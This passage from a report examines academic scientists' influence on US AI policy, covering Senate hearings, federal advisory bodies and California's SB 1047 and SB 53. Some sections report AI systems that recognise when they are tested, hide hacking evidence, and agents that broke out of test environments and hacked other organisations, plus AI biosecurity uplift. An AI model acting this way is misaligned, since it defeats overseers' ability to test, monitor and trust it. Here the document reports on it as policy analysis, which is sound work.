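Amodei agreed with most of this but had different evidence. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. AI tools could already supply part of it, though unreliably, and Amodei expected they might supply all of it within two or three years.

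Russell cited the nearest public equivalent to Anthropic's study, an experiment with MIT students in which chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Anthropic's study went into more depth, but the senators had only Amodei's account of its results. Several developers added safeguards in 2025, which suggests that his forecast was partly right but does not show that AI can supply every missing step.

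Amodei's first recommendation was that the government secure the supply of chips and keep advanced AI away from hostile countries. Of his recommendations, this one most clearly suited an American developer, and neither professor listed it among his main proposals.

### What the senators asked

Blumenthal began with the 2024 election, and the witnesses discussed fake videos, labels and disinformation tailored to individual voters. Amy Klobuchar asked about telephone scams that clone a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was concerned about musicians, including a singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before a woman's song appeared. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, raised the ownership of AI companies, a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI.

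Few of these questions fell within the professors' research. Russell said he was no expert on copyright and suggested that the committee invite his Berkeley colleague Pamela Samuelson. He answered more readily on China, which he had visited the month before, and said that its companies mostly built inferior copies of Western systems. By early 2025, the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made that judgement look outdated. A committee may give a witness's views on geopolitics more weight than they deserve if it regards him as one of the "godfathers of AI".

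Hawley also asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and Amodei accepted press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10%. No senator asked the professors about their research funding. Bengio himself raised the subject of commercial ties, in an exchange about giving researchers access to data. He said that many academics, though not all, have no such ties and that they need to protect their reputations, which makes them a good yardstick, even if not a perfect one.

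### What became of the proposals

The professors lent their authority to several ideas that Congress was already discussing before they testified. In his opening statement, Blumenthal had listed licensing, outside audits, labels on AI content and access to data for researchers as measures on which the two parties were moving closer.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. It included licensing by an independent oversight body, testing before release, reporting of harmful incidents, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and Congress did not enact it. Before the July hearing, the two senators had introduced a bill that would have denied AI companies the legal protection websites have from liability for what their users post. Hawley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent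 that December, but Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to block it.

The two senators tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. This requirement resembles the testing Amodei had recommended and Russell's demand that companies demonstrate safety first. A year later the United States still had no federal licensing regime for AI.

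Congress did act on one abuse that Blumenthal raised in July 2023. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent. Bengio had told the subcommittee that the penalties for counterfeiting a person should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money, but the victims who campaigned for the Act probably had more influence on it than he did.

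### Closed forums and dissenting academics

Between September and December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators listened to executives, researchers and campaigners. Musk, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attended the first. Bengio and Andrew Ng took part in one on "doomsday scenarios" in December. Ng, a computer scientist with a Stanford post and several companies, considers the fear of extinction far-fetched. The forums thus included a disagreement that the July panel had lacked, but the public could not watch it. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and innovation, but they did not propose a licensing agency.

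LeCun publicly disagreed with Bengio, telling the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that releasing models openly was good for both safety and innovation. At the time he worked for Meta, which was releasing its models for anyone to download, so senators could not easily separate his scientific opinion from his employer's strategy. He may well have been right, but he lacked the independence that Bengio had claimed for many academics.

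### Former employees as witnesses

In September 2024 the subcommittee that had heard Bengio and Russell held a hearing for insiders. The witnesses were former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, former Google employee Margaret Mitchell and former Meta employee David Evan Harris. By then Toner had a post at Georgetown University and Harris had one at Berkeley, so counting witnesses by current affiliation would have put both among the academics.

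Hinton spoke at a private Senate briefing on 16 September 2026. Stan (2026) reported beforehand in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the other speakers would be Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The Senate's rules on written statements and transcripts did not apply because a senator, rather than a committee, had convened the briefing, so outsiders have no official record of what Hinton told the senators.

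On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo testified publicly to a subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He had forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. The second reason is close to the one Hinton gave for leaving Google.

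His personal guess was that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would fully automate their own research by the end of 2028. He was especially concerned that people would stop noticing when AI systems pursued goals of their own. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Researchers are also losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down, and models skilled at hacking might hide the evidence of what they did.

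Kokotajlo asked for far more transparency and for companies to devote less of their computing power to AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and suggested 10% instead, as an example. His request was more specific than anything Bengio or Russell had proposed in 2023 to slow development, and a regulator could in principle measure compliance.

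A viewer's comment beneath his published statement also names Paul Ohm and Chris Painter as witnesses. Ohm is a law professor at Georgetown, so if the comment is right, the hearing had a university witness, though not a computer scientist. Another law professor, Neil Richards of Washington University, testified in the 2025–26 Congress at a hearing of the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and AI.

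The New York City Council also heard from recently departed employees at a hearing on AI risk in October 2026. Judging by these few hearings, former employees have become serious rivals to professors but have not replaced them. Sanders still turned to Hinton when he wanted a scientist to explain the danger to fellow lawmakers.

### What insiders and professors can know

A former employee can describe how a company makes decisions, what its staff say in private and whether managers follow their own safety rules. Professors usually learn such things only when someone leaks or publishes them. Even formal requests for information can fail. Russell told the senators in 2023 that he had spent three years negotiating a joint research project with a large social media platform, which pulled out at the end. An official at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told Russell he was about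 the tenth person to tell him the same story.

However, an insider's knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and much of his testimony two years later relied on public sources. For example, he quoted a statement by Dan Selsam, who works at OpenAI, on how far its researchers now rely on AI to understand their own work. Former employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements or kept shares, and Senate witnesses do not have to disclose either on a form.

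Professors can do research that does not depend on any one company's goodwill, as Russell's group did with the Go programs, and other scientists can repeat it. They can also judge whether a problem is specific to one developer or comes from the method all developers use. But they cannot examine an unreleased model or an internal incident unless the company gives them access.

Outside investigators are supposed to fill this gap, but they too need permission. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, six days on its premises and let it investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue agents.

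## Scientific advisory bodies of the US executive branch

The White House and federal departments appoint advisers for years at a time, while a congressional committee questions a scientist for an afternoon. Under President Biden, university scientists held most seats on the president's science council. President Trump gave them one of 13 seats when he filled the council again in March 2026.

### The rules for outside advisers

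The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that the president or an agency sets up to get advice from people outside the federal government. Before such a committee can meet, the government must file a charter stating its purpose, its expected costs and the official it reports to. The charter normally expires after two years, so a committee can end without anyone deciding to abolish it. The committee must announce its meetings in advance, let the public attend and send comments, and release its papers. It may close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, and subcommittees that report only to the full committee can usually meet in private.

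The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work the committee has to do. This doesn't guarantee scientists a seat, and courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement. A federal judge enforced it in 2020, ruling that a presidential commission on policing broke the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement.

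Ethics rules depend on how the government classifies each member. Professors usually serve as special government employees, whom the government appoints for their own expertise and for no more than 130 days a year. They must disclose their finances, normally in confidence, and generally may not advise on a matter that would affect them financially. Officials can waive this ban if they certify that the need for someone's services outweighs the conflict. Advisers whose only stake is their job are also exempt if the matter affects their employer no differently from the rest of its industry. This exemption does not cover shares in the employer.

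Other members are representatives, who speak for a group such as a trade union or an industry. The conflict-of-interest laws mostly do not apply to them, because they are appointed to represent that group's views. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies had improperly appointed experts as representatives, so nobody checked them for conflicts.

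### Three bodies under Biden

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the president on all areas of science policy. A Nature article, republished by Scientific American as *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, counted the academics on successive councils. Besides its chairs, Biden's council had 28 members, of whom 19 were academic researchers and nine came from industry and government.

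In 2023 the council set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. Its leaders were the physicist Laura Greene of Florida State University and the mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked the public for ideas on questions such as how people could still find trustworthy information once anyone could generate convincing fakes. Both are distinguished scientists, but neither had made a career of studying AI risk.

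The council's main report on AI, published in April 2024, dealt mostly with using AI to speed up research. It recommended giving researchers wider access to computing power and government data. This may have been good advice, but it would also have benefited the university scientists who made up most of the council.

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in a law passed in early 2021, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its members. The Commerce Department named the first 27 in 2022. At least seven held university posts, including Daniel Ho of Stanford and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell. According to Government Technology's *Who Serves on the New National AI Advisory Committee*, the head of a non-profit chaired the committee and a Google executive was vice chair. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Christina Montgomery of IBM were also members. Of the four people added in 2024,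 only Christopher Howard worked at a university. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) describes him as the chief operating officer of Arizona State, a management position.

NAIAC produced many short recommendations. The list on its *National AI Advisory Committee* page includes a November 2023 recommendation on reporting adverse events, which would let the government spot new AI risks much as medicine regulators spot side effects. Others covered how agencies buy AI and how to teach the public about it.

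The Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Of its 22 members, 13 ran companies, five worked for non-profits or think tanks, and three held public office. The company heads included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Fei-Fei Li, who later advised California on its AI policy, was the only university scientist. In November 2024 the board produced a voluntary framework that divided safety responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others.

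A Democratic administration chose mostly chief executives for the federal advisory body with "AI safety" in its name. Whether an administration consulted professors depended on the subject as well as the party in power.

| Body | Mandate | University members | Main work on AI | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCAST under Biden | Advise the president on all science and technology | 19 of 28, without the chairs | 2023 working group; 2024 report on AI in research | Ended with Biden's term |
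| NAIAC | Advise the president on AI | At least 7 of the first 27 | Many short recommendations | Law still in force; government sought new members |
| Homeland Security board | Advise the department on AI in infrastructure | 1 of 22 | Voluntary framework, November 2024 | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
| PCAST under Trump since 2025 | Advise the president on all science and technology | 1 of 13 at the March 2026 appointments | Study of AI risks, commissioned in October 2026 | Active |

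### Changes since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees. Trump revoked the executive order under which Biden had created the AI board.

NAIAC was harder to remove because it was created by statute. Its members serve three-year terms, so terms that began in 2022 ended in 2025 unless renewed. Sometime after the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for nominations to the committee and said that members might have to advise on topics in the plan, such as AI innovation and infrastructure.

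Trump re-established PCAST within days of taking office but appointed nobody to it for 14 months. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 members and two co-chairs. The co-chairs are the venture capitalist David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to the job titles in FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*, seven members come from large computing companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Dell and two from Oracle), two are venture capitalists, two run nuclear energy companies, and one co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

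The remaining member is John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. He works on quantum computing and co-founded a company in that field. The 13 members therefore include no university scientist who specialises in AI.

Trump's first-term council was much more academic, with seven university scientists among its 13 members. The White House said in March that it would appoint more people to the second-term council, which can have up to 24 members. That left nine or eleven places, depending on whether the co-chairs count toward the limit.

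Some headlines, such as Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026), went further than the list of members justifies. Three of the executives have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Sergey Brin, Huang and Lisa Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, also sat on Biden's council. The council has technical knowledge, but most of its members have a large financial interest in the technologies they advise on.

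### University scientists and the government's model testers

The Commerce Department also has a unit that tests AI models, which Biden's administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. University scientists could join its staff, and from February 2024 their universities could join a consortium of more than 200 companies, research institutions and other organisations. Consortium members help develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI systems, but they do not decide which models the government tests or what it publishes.

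In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and making voluntary testing agreements with developers. By autumn 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump wanted the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

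AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The end of publication matters most to university scientists outside the consortium. They can check the methods behind a published test and point out its errors, but they can't do this when the results go only to officials. Sayash Kapoor, who is about to join the faculty at Berkeley, told AP that there was still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a test of the final result would miss.

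CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. If so, Kratsios would supervise people who test for AI risks while co-chairing the council that advises on them. AP describes critics who worry that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, and others who think being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money.

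### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

After AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations that summer, Trump met technology executives at the White House. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with him. It commits each company to four layers of control, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists:

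- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, though it leaves open making these steps law. A university group could in principle serve as the external auditor, but the accord reserves no role for academics. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also lacks a government-appointed auditor and a common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves.

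The auditor would depend on the company for access, as METR did at OpenAI. AP notes that developers can also skip outside evaluations. Trump also said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name any possible members.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its risk study

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes their careers. All four trained as lawyers and none has been a research scientist, though Clayton also has an engineering degree. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, who is now a PCAST member.

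The force isn't legally an advisory committee, because the 1972 Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. It therefore needs neither a balanced membership nor open meetings. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and industry, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. After the force's first meeting, on 15 October, the White House gave a list that added civil liberties advocates and law enforcement agencies. Neither list mentions scientists or universities.

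Scientists can still contribute indirectly. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force decided at that meeting to commission a PCAST report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Martinis is on the council, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely write the council's reports. Outside scientists can also submit comments because the 1972 Act covers PCAST, but none of these routes gives scientists control over the report's conclusions.

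Clayton said that Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. In September, a month before the commission, Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He may be right, but he has taken a public position on the question he is now supposed to investigate. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has publicly taken the opposite position, but his co-writers and reviewers include people who disagree with him. The credibility of the PCAST study will depend on whether Sacks allows similar disagreement.

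Some council members have an even more direct interest in the result. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg signed the September accord for Nvidia and Meta, and Brin co-founded Google, another signatory. If the council reported that voluntary controls were inadequate, it would be criticising an accord that two of its members had just signed.

### The argument over industry advisers

The administration wants advisers who will help the United States stay ahead of China. Sacks said on his appointment that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads-and wins" in AI (dpa-AFX, *David Sacks And Michael Kratsios Named Co-chairs Of PCAST*, 2026). Clayton regards being first as a safety measure because he thinks a country that leads in AI can deal better with the risks, especially those from its adversaries. That view gives the administration a reason to consult the people who build the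 chips, data centres and models.

Trump also distrusts universities. In his order re-establishing PCAST, he claimed that "ideological dogmas" threatened science by putting group identity above achievement and bringing politics into the scientific method. That claim is an argument against relying on academic institutions, but it doesn't explain why the council has so few scientists of any political persuasion.

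A better argument for appointing executives to a council is that any serious study of AI risk needs the inside information that companies have and professors lack. But a council could get that information by calling executives as witnesses, without giving them a say in its recommendations.

Critics mainly object that the advisers would profit from their own advice. In R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that nearly all of them have a direct financial stake in the policies they are supposed to assess. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. The ethics rules might bar some members from particular discussions, but a member with a waiver can still take part, and the ban may not cover broad questions of AI policy.

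Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March that the council had no biologist. The gap became more serious in October, when the administration asked the council to assess biosecurity. Engineers can judge what a model is able to do, but they need a biologist to tell whether its instructions for making a pathogen would work.

Advisers can also depend on the president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors. Because Huang owes his job partly to Trump, he has little reason to tell him that his AI policy is dangerous.

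House Democrats asked the White House for a formal report on PCAST's membership and plans before the March appointments. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate ties between the White House and industry, among other subjects. They will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

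## Academics in California's frontier AI laws

In August 2024, four of the best-known academics in AI publicly disagreed about California's SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and Russell wanted it to pass, while Fei-Fei Li wanted the bill's author to work with her on a different law. Because the bill contained specific definitions and penalties, their disagreement is easier to pin down than most disputes about AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked Li and two others to advise him on what to do instead. Their report shaped the law he signed a year later.

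### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a scale no existing model had reached. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous capabilities, put safeguards in place and undergo yearly audits. According to Fortune (2024), they could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

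The most disputed part was liability. According to the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), a developer would have had to pay for damage only if all of these conditions held:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure.
- The model was above the size thresholds.
- A search engine or a weaker model could not have enabled the same harm.
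- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

Wiener softened the bill in mid-August. He dropped criminal penalties and a proposed state office for frontier models, and he replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Li and many other academic opponents had written against the earlier version.

### The supporters' case

In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* of 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. They stressed that it required no licence or government permission before training or release. Bengio and Russell had asked Congress for much more a year earlier, when both wanted licensing.

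The four professors' best argument was that large developers had already promised to do most of what the law would require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies had committed to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to release a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. A law would hold them to that promise and prevent a careless competitor from gaining an advantage. The professors also wrote that if the dangers were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them.

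Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) notes that the open letter from academics followed in early September. Its 81 signatories included Gary Marcus, whose main concern was not extinction. They acknowledged differing views of the bill and the risks, but argued that if the threat of liability stops a developer from releasing a model, the developer must think the risk of catastrophe is too high. This does not quite follow, because a developer might also fear legal costs or a mistaken verdict.

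Bengio made a related case in *Fortune* on 15 August, writing that companies should not grade their own homework. But in the same article he praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk. Only the bill's outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit would have given anyone else a say in those assessments.

### The opponents' case

In an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Li (2024) was mainly concerned about open models. Developers publish the weights of these models, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and adapt them. University researchers depend on open models because they cannot afford to train comparable ones. If a company is held responsible for what strangers do with a published model, it may stop publishing, and universities would lose a research tool even though the bill does not cover their own models. Li also objected that the bill ignored bias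 and deepfakes, and that its size threshold was arbitrary.

Li's article misleadingly said that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would therefore fear losing the software they had downloaded. Bengio replied that developers had to be able to shut down only models still under their control, an exception designed for open-source developers. This correction does not affect the liability argument. The signatories of the September letter conceded that the bill might make developers think harder before releasing weights, but did not consider this bad. Both sides thought the bill could reduce open releases, but they disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth it.

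A different objection came from faculty, postdocs and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, joined by postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. In a statement quoted by CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that also opposed the bill, they criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and of tests for dangerous capabilities. This is a serious problem for a law based on such tests, because a developer cannot easily show that it took reasonable care if nobody agrees on how to measure the danger. The bill's supporters answered that developers were already running these tests and acting on the results, so the law could refer to standards that would improve over time.

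The dispute also divided academics at Berkeley. Twenty-eight of the 81 academics who signed the September letter worked or studied there, while other Berkeley researchers signed the statement against the bill. Ion Stoica, who directs a computing laboratory at Berkeley and co-founded the software company Databricks, also opposed the bill, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

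### Li's company and its investors

Li's byline described her as a computer scientist and did not mention that she was building a company, World Labs. Goldman (2024) had reported three months earlier that its investors included Radical Ventures, where Li was a scientific partner, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 2 August, four days before Li's article, a16z (2024) sent Wiener its own letter against the bill. Brice (2024) recounts in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* that Casado, a partner at the firm, was a particularly forceful opponent of the bill. Li, Casado and Torenberg (2025) say in *Fei-Fei Li* that Casado was also an early investor in World Labs.

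Politicians relied on Li as an academic. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, citing Li's standing as California's top AI researcher. In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that neither *Fortune* nor these politicians mentioned Li's company or its link to Andreessen Horowitz.

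The complaint about disclosure is justified, because readers could not take account of an interest they did not know about. The case that Li was writing for her investors is much weaker. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* gives World Labs' initial funding as $230 million, and training a single model covered by the bill would have cost over two fifths of that. The company was therefore unlikely to come under the bill soon, although Andreessen Horowitz had other AI investments to protect. Li's argument also fits her other job, helping to run Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and academics without any investors made the same case about open models.

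The bill's supporters also had connections. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's article, as *Fortune* disclosed at the end. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after opponents used it to discredit his lobbying, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Opinion writers, unlike witnesses in the US House of Representatives, do not have to fill in a disclosure form, so readers depend on them and their editors to disclose such interests.

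### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He considered it too broad and wanted future legislation to focus on AI in high-risk settings, according to Fortune. In his veto message, he argued that singling out the largest models could create a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Li had objected to the threshold on similar grounds.

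On the same day, Newsom announced that Li would help develop new guardrails with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Chayes is dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. Newsom had appointed Li, a leading opponent of the bill, but none of the four professors who had written to him supporting it.

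Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the report's lead writers, and another 18 people advised or helped to write and edit. Fourteen of the 23 authors were at Stanford. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, Stoica, who had opposed it, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many of the more alarming claims about AI. None of the authors listed a company as their affiliation. Li listed only Stanford, though she was chief executive of World Labs and, according to her *Fortune* profile, on leave from her professorship.

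The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited public comments. It received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and non-profit organisations each contributing at least a quarter. It summarised the criticism without naming the critics, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies or independent scientists prompted a particular change.

### What changed between March and June

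Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Its most important addition was new evidence of danger. The report cited OpenAI's statement in April that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic's addition of precautionary safeguards to a new model in May. It also cited models that detect when someone is testing them.

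This evidence partly supported the four professors, who had predicted that the case for SB 1047 would become more obvious within a year. Li was now co-leading a report that took seriously the risks the bill was meant to address, though the evidence did not show that the bill was the right response.

The group made several other changes:

- It said more about how state rules should fit with federal law and with rules elsewhere.
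- It discussed whether compulsory disclosure might breach the constitutional right to free speech.
- It considered legal protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.
- It placed more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition, so that regulators would not drown in reports.
- It criticised thresholds based only on computing power more strongly.

Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws when Newsom announced the report in a press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). He used the academics' authority in his quarrel with the president, but the report itself neither supported nor opposed any particular law.

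### The argument from history

Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers can act on evidence other than observed harm, in response to the objection that the worst harms from AI are hypothetical. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would be devastating. For AI, they proposed combining experiments and simulations with lessons from earlier technologies.

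Their internet example concerns early design decisions. In the 1970s, researchers were already warning about weak computer security. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of those machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and were much harder to remove by the time the internet became commercial.

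Tobacco and oil show what happens when companies know more than the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they cast doubt on the evidence. In 1966 the United States required only a one-line warning on packets. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, but the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should "trust but verify". Developers understand their products best, so they should report what they know, and independent experts should be able to check it.

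The California Report on Frontier AI Policy balanced these cases with pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where regulation reduced harm without ruining an industry. It did not suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Some commenters pointed out that AI developers voluntarily publish safety reports, which supplied much of the new evidence in the final version.

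The argument's main weakness is its choice of cases. In all three of the longer cases, the people who warned of danger turned out to be right. Cases in which experts raised a false alarm and regulation held back something useful would have shown how often early action is a mistake. The cases are better evidence for disclosure and independent checking than for strict limits on AI development, since disclosure and checking do relatively little harm if the warnings prove wrong. The group's recommendations were modest enough to fit that evidence.

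### What the group proposed

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy first called for developers to publish more about five subjects: where they get their data, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test before release, and what happens once people use the models. It relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about reducing risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models. Bommasani helped create the index, so the report was partly citing its own contributors' work. That is common in expert reports, but it is also an example of prior commitment.

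The group wanted outside researchers to test models, because developers can overlook a danger or play it down in what they publish. Many developers' terms of use let them ban or even sue people who look for safety flaws. A "safe harbor" would protect researchers who do this in good faith, as similar arrangements protect those who look for holes in computer security. The group also suggested that whistleblower laws might cover dangerous conduct that is not illegal, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.

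They proposed an incident reporting system for harm that occurs after release. Developers would have to report incidents, users could report them voluntarily, and the government would pass reports to the agencies responsible for each field. Some of the authors had recommended such a system to the federal government in 2023 through NAIAC, the national AI advisory committee. The federal government had not set one up, but California was about to create one.

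The last question was which models the rules should cover. Bommasani and colleagues advised against using general measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done. They thought computing power could serve as a simple first filter but not the only test, since it is a poor guide to how people use a model. Tests of dangerous capabilities and measures of a model's reach would track the actual risk more closely, but neither was reliable enough to use yet.

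### From the report to SB 53

Wiener was already working on another bill, SB 53. The version the state Senate passed on 28 May 2025 was mainly a whistleblower bill, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, a few weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety practices and report incidents. This sequence is unusually good evidence that academic advice influenced a law. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill implemented the group's recommendations, and Russell supported it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, one year after the veto.

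The Act does not follow all of the group's advice:

| The group's proposal | What SB 53 requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they protect model weights | Adopted |
| Publish tests done before release | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played | Adopted |
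| Disclose data sources and effects after release | Nothing on either, though a separate 2024 law covers training data | Absent |
| Independent assessment of risk | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Weakened |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Nothing | Absent |
| Broad protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees whose work involves serious safety risks | Weakened |
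| Incident reports from developers and users | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, and the public may report them | Adopted |
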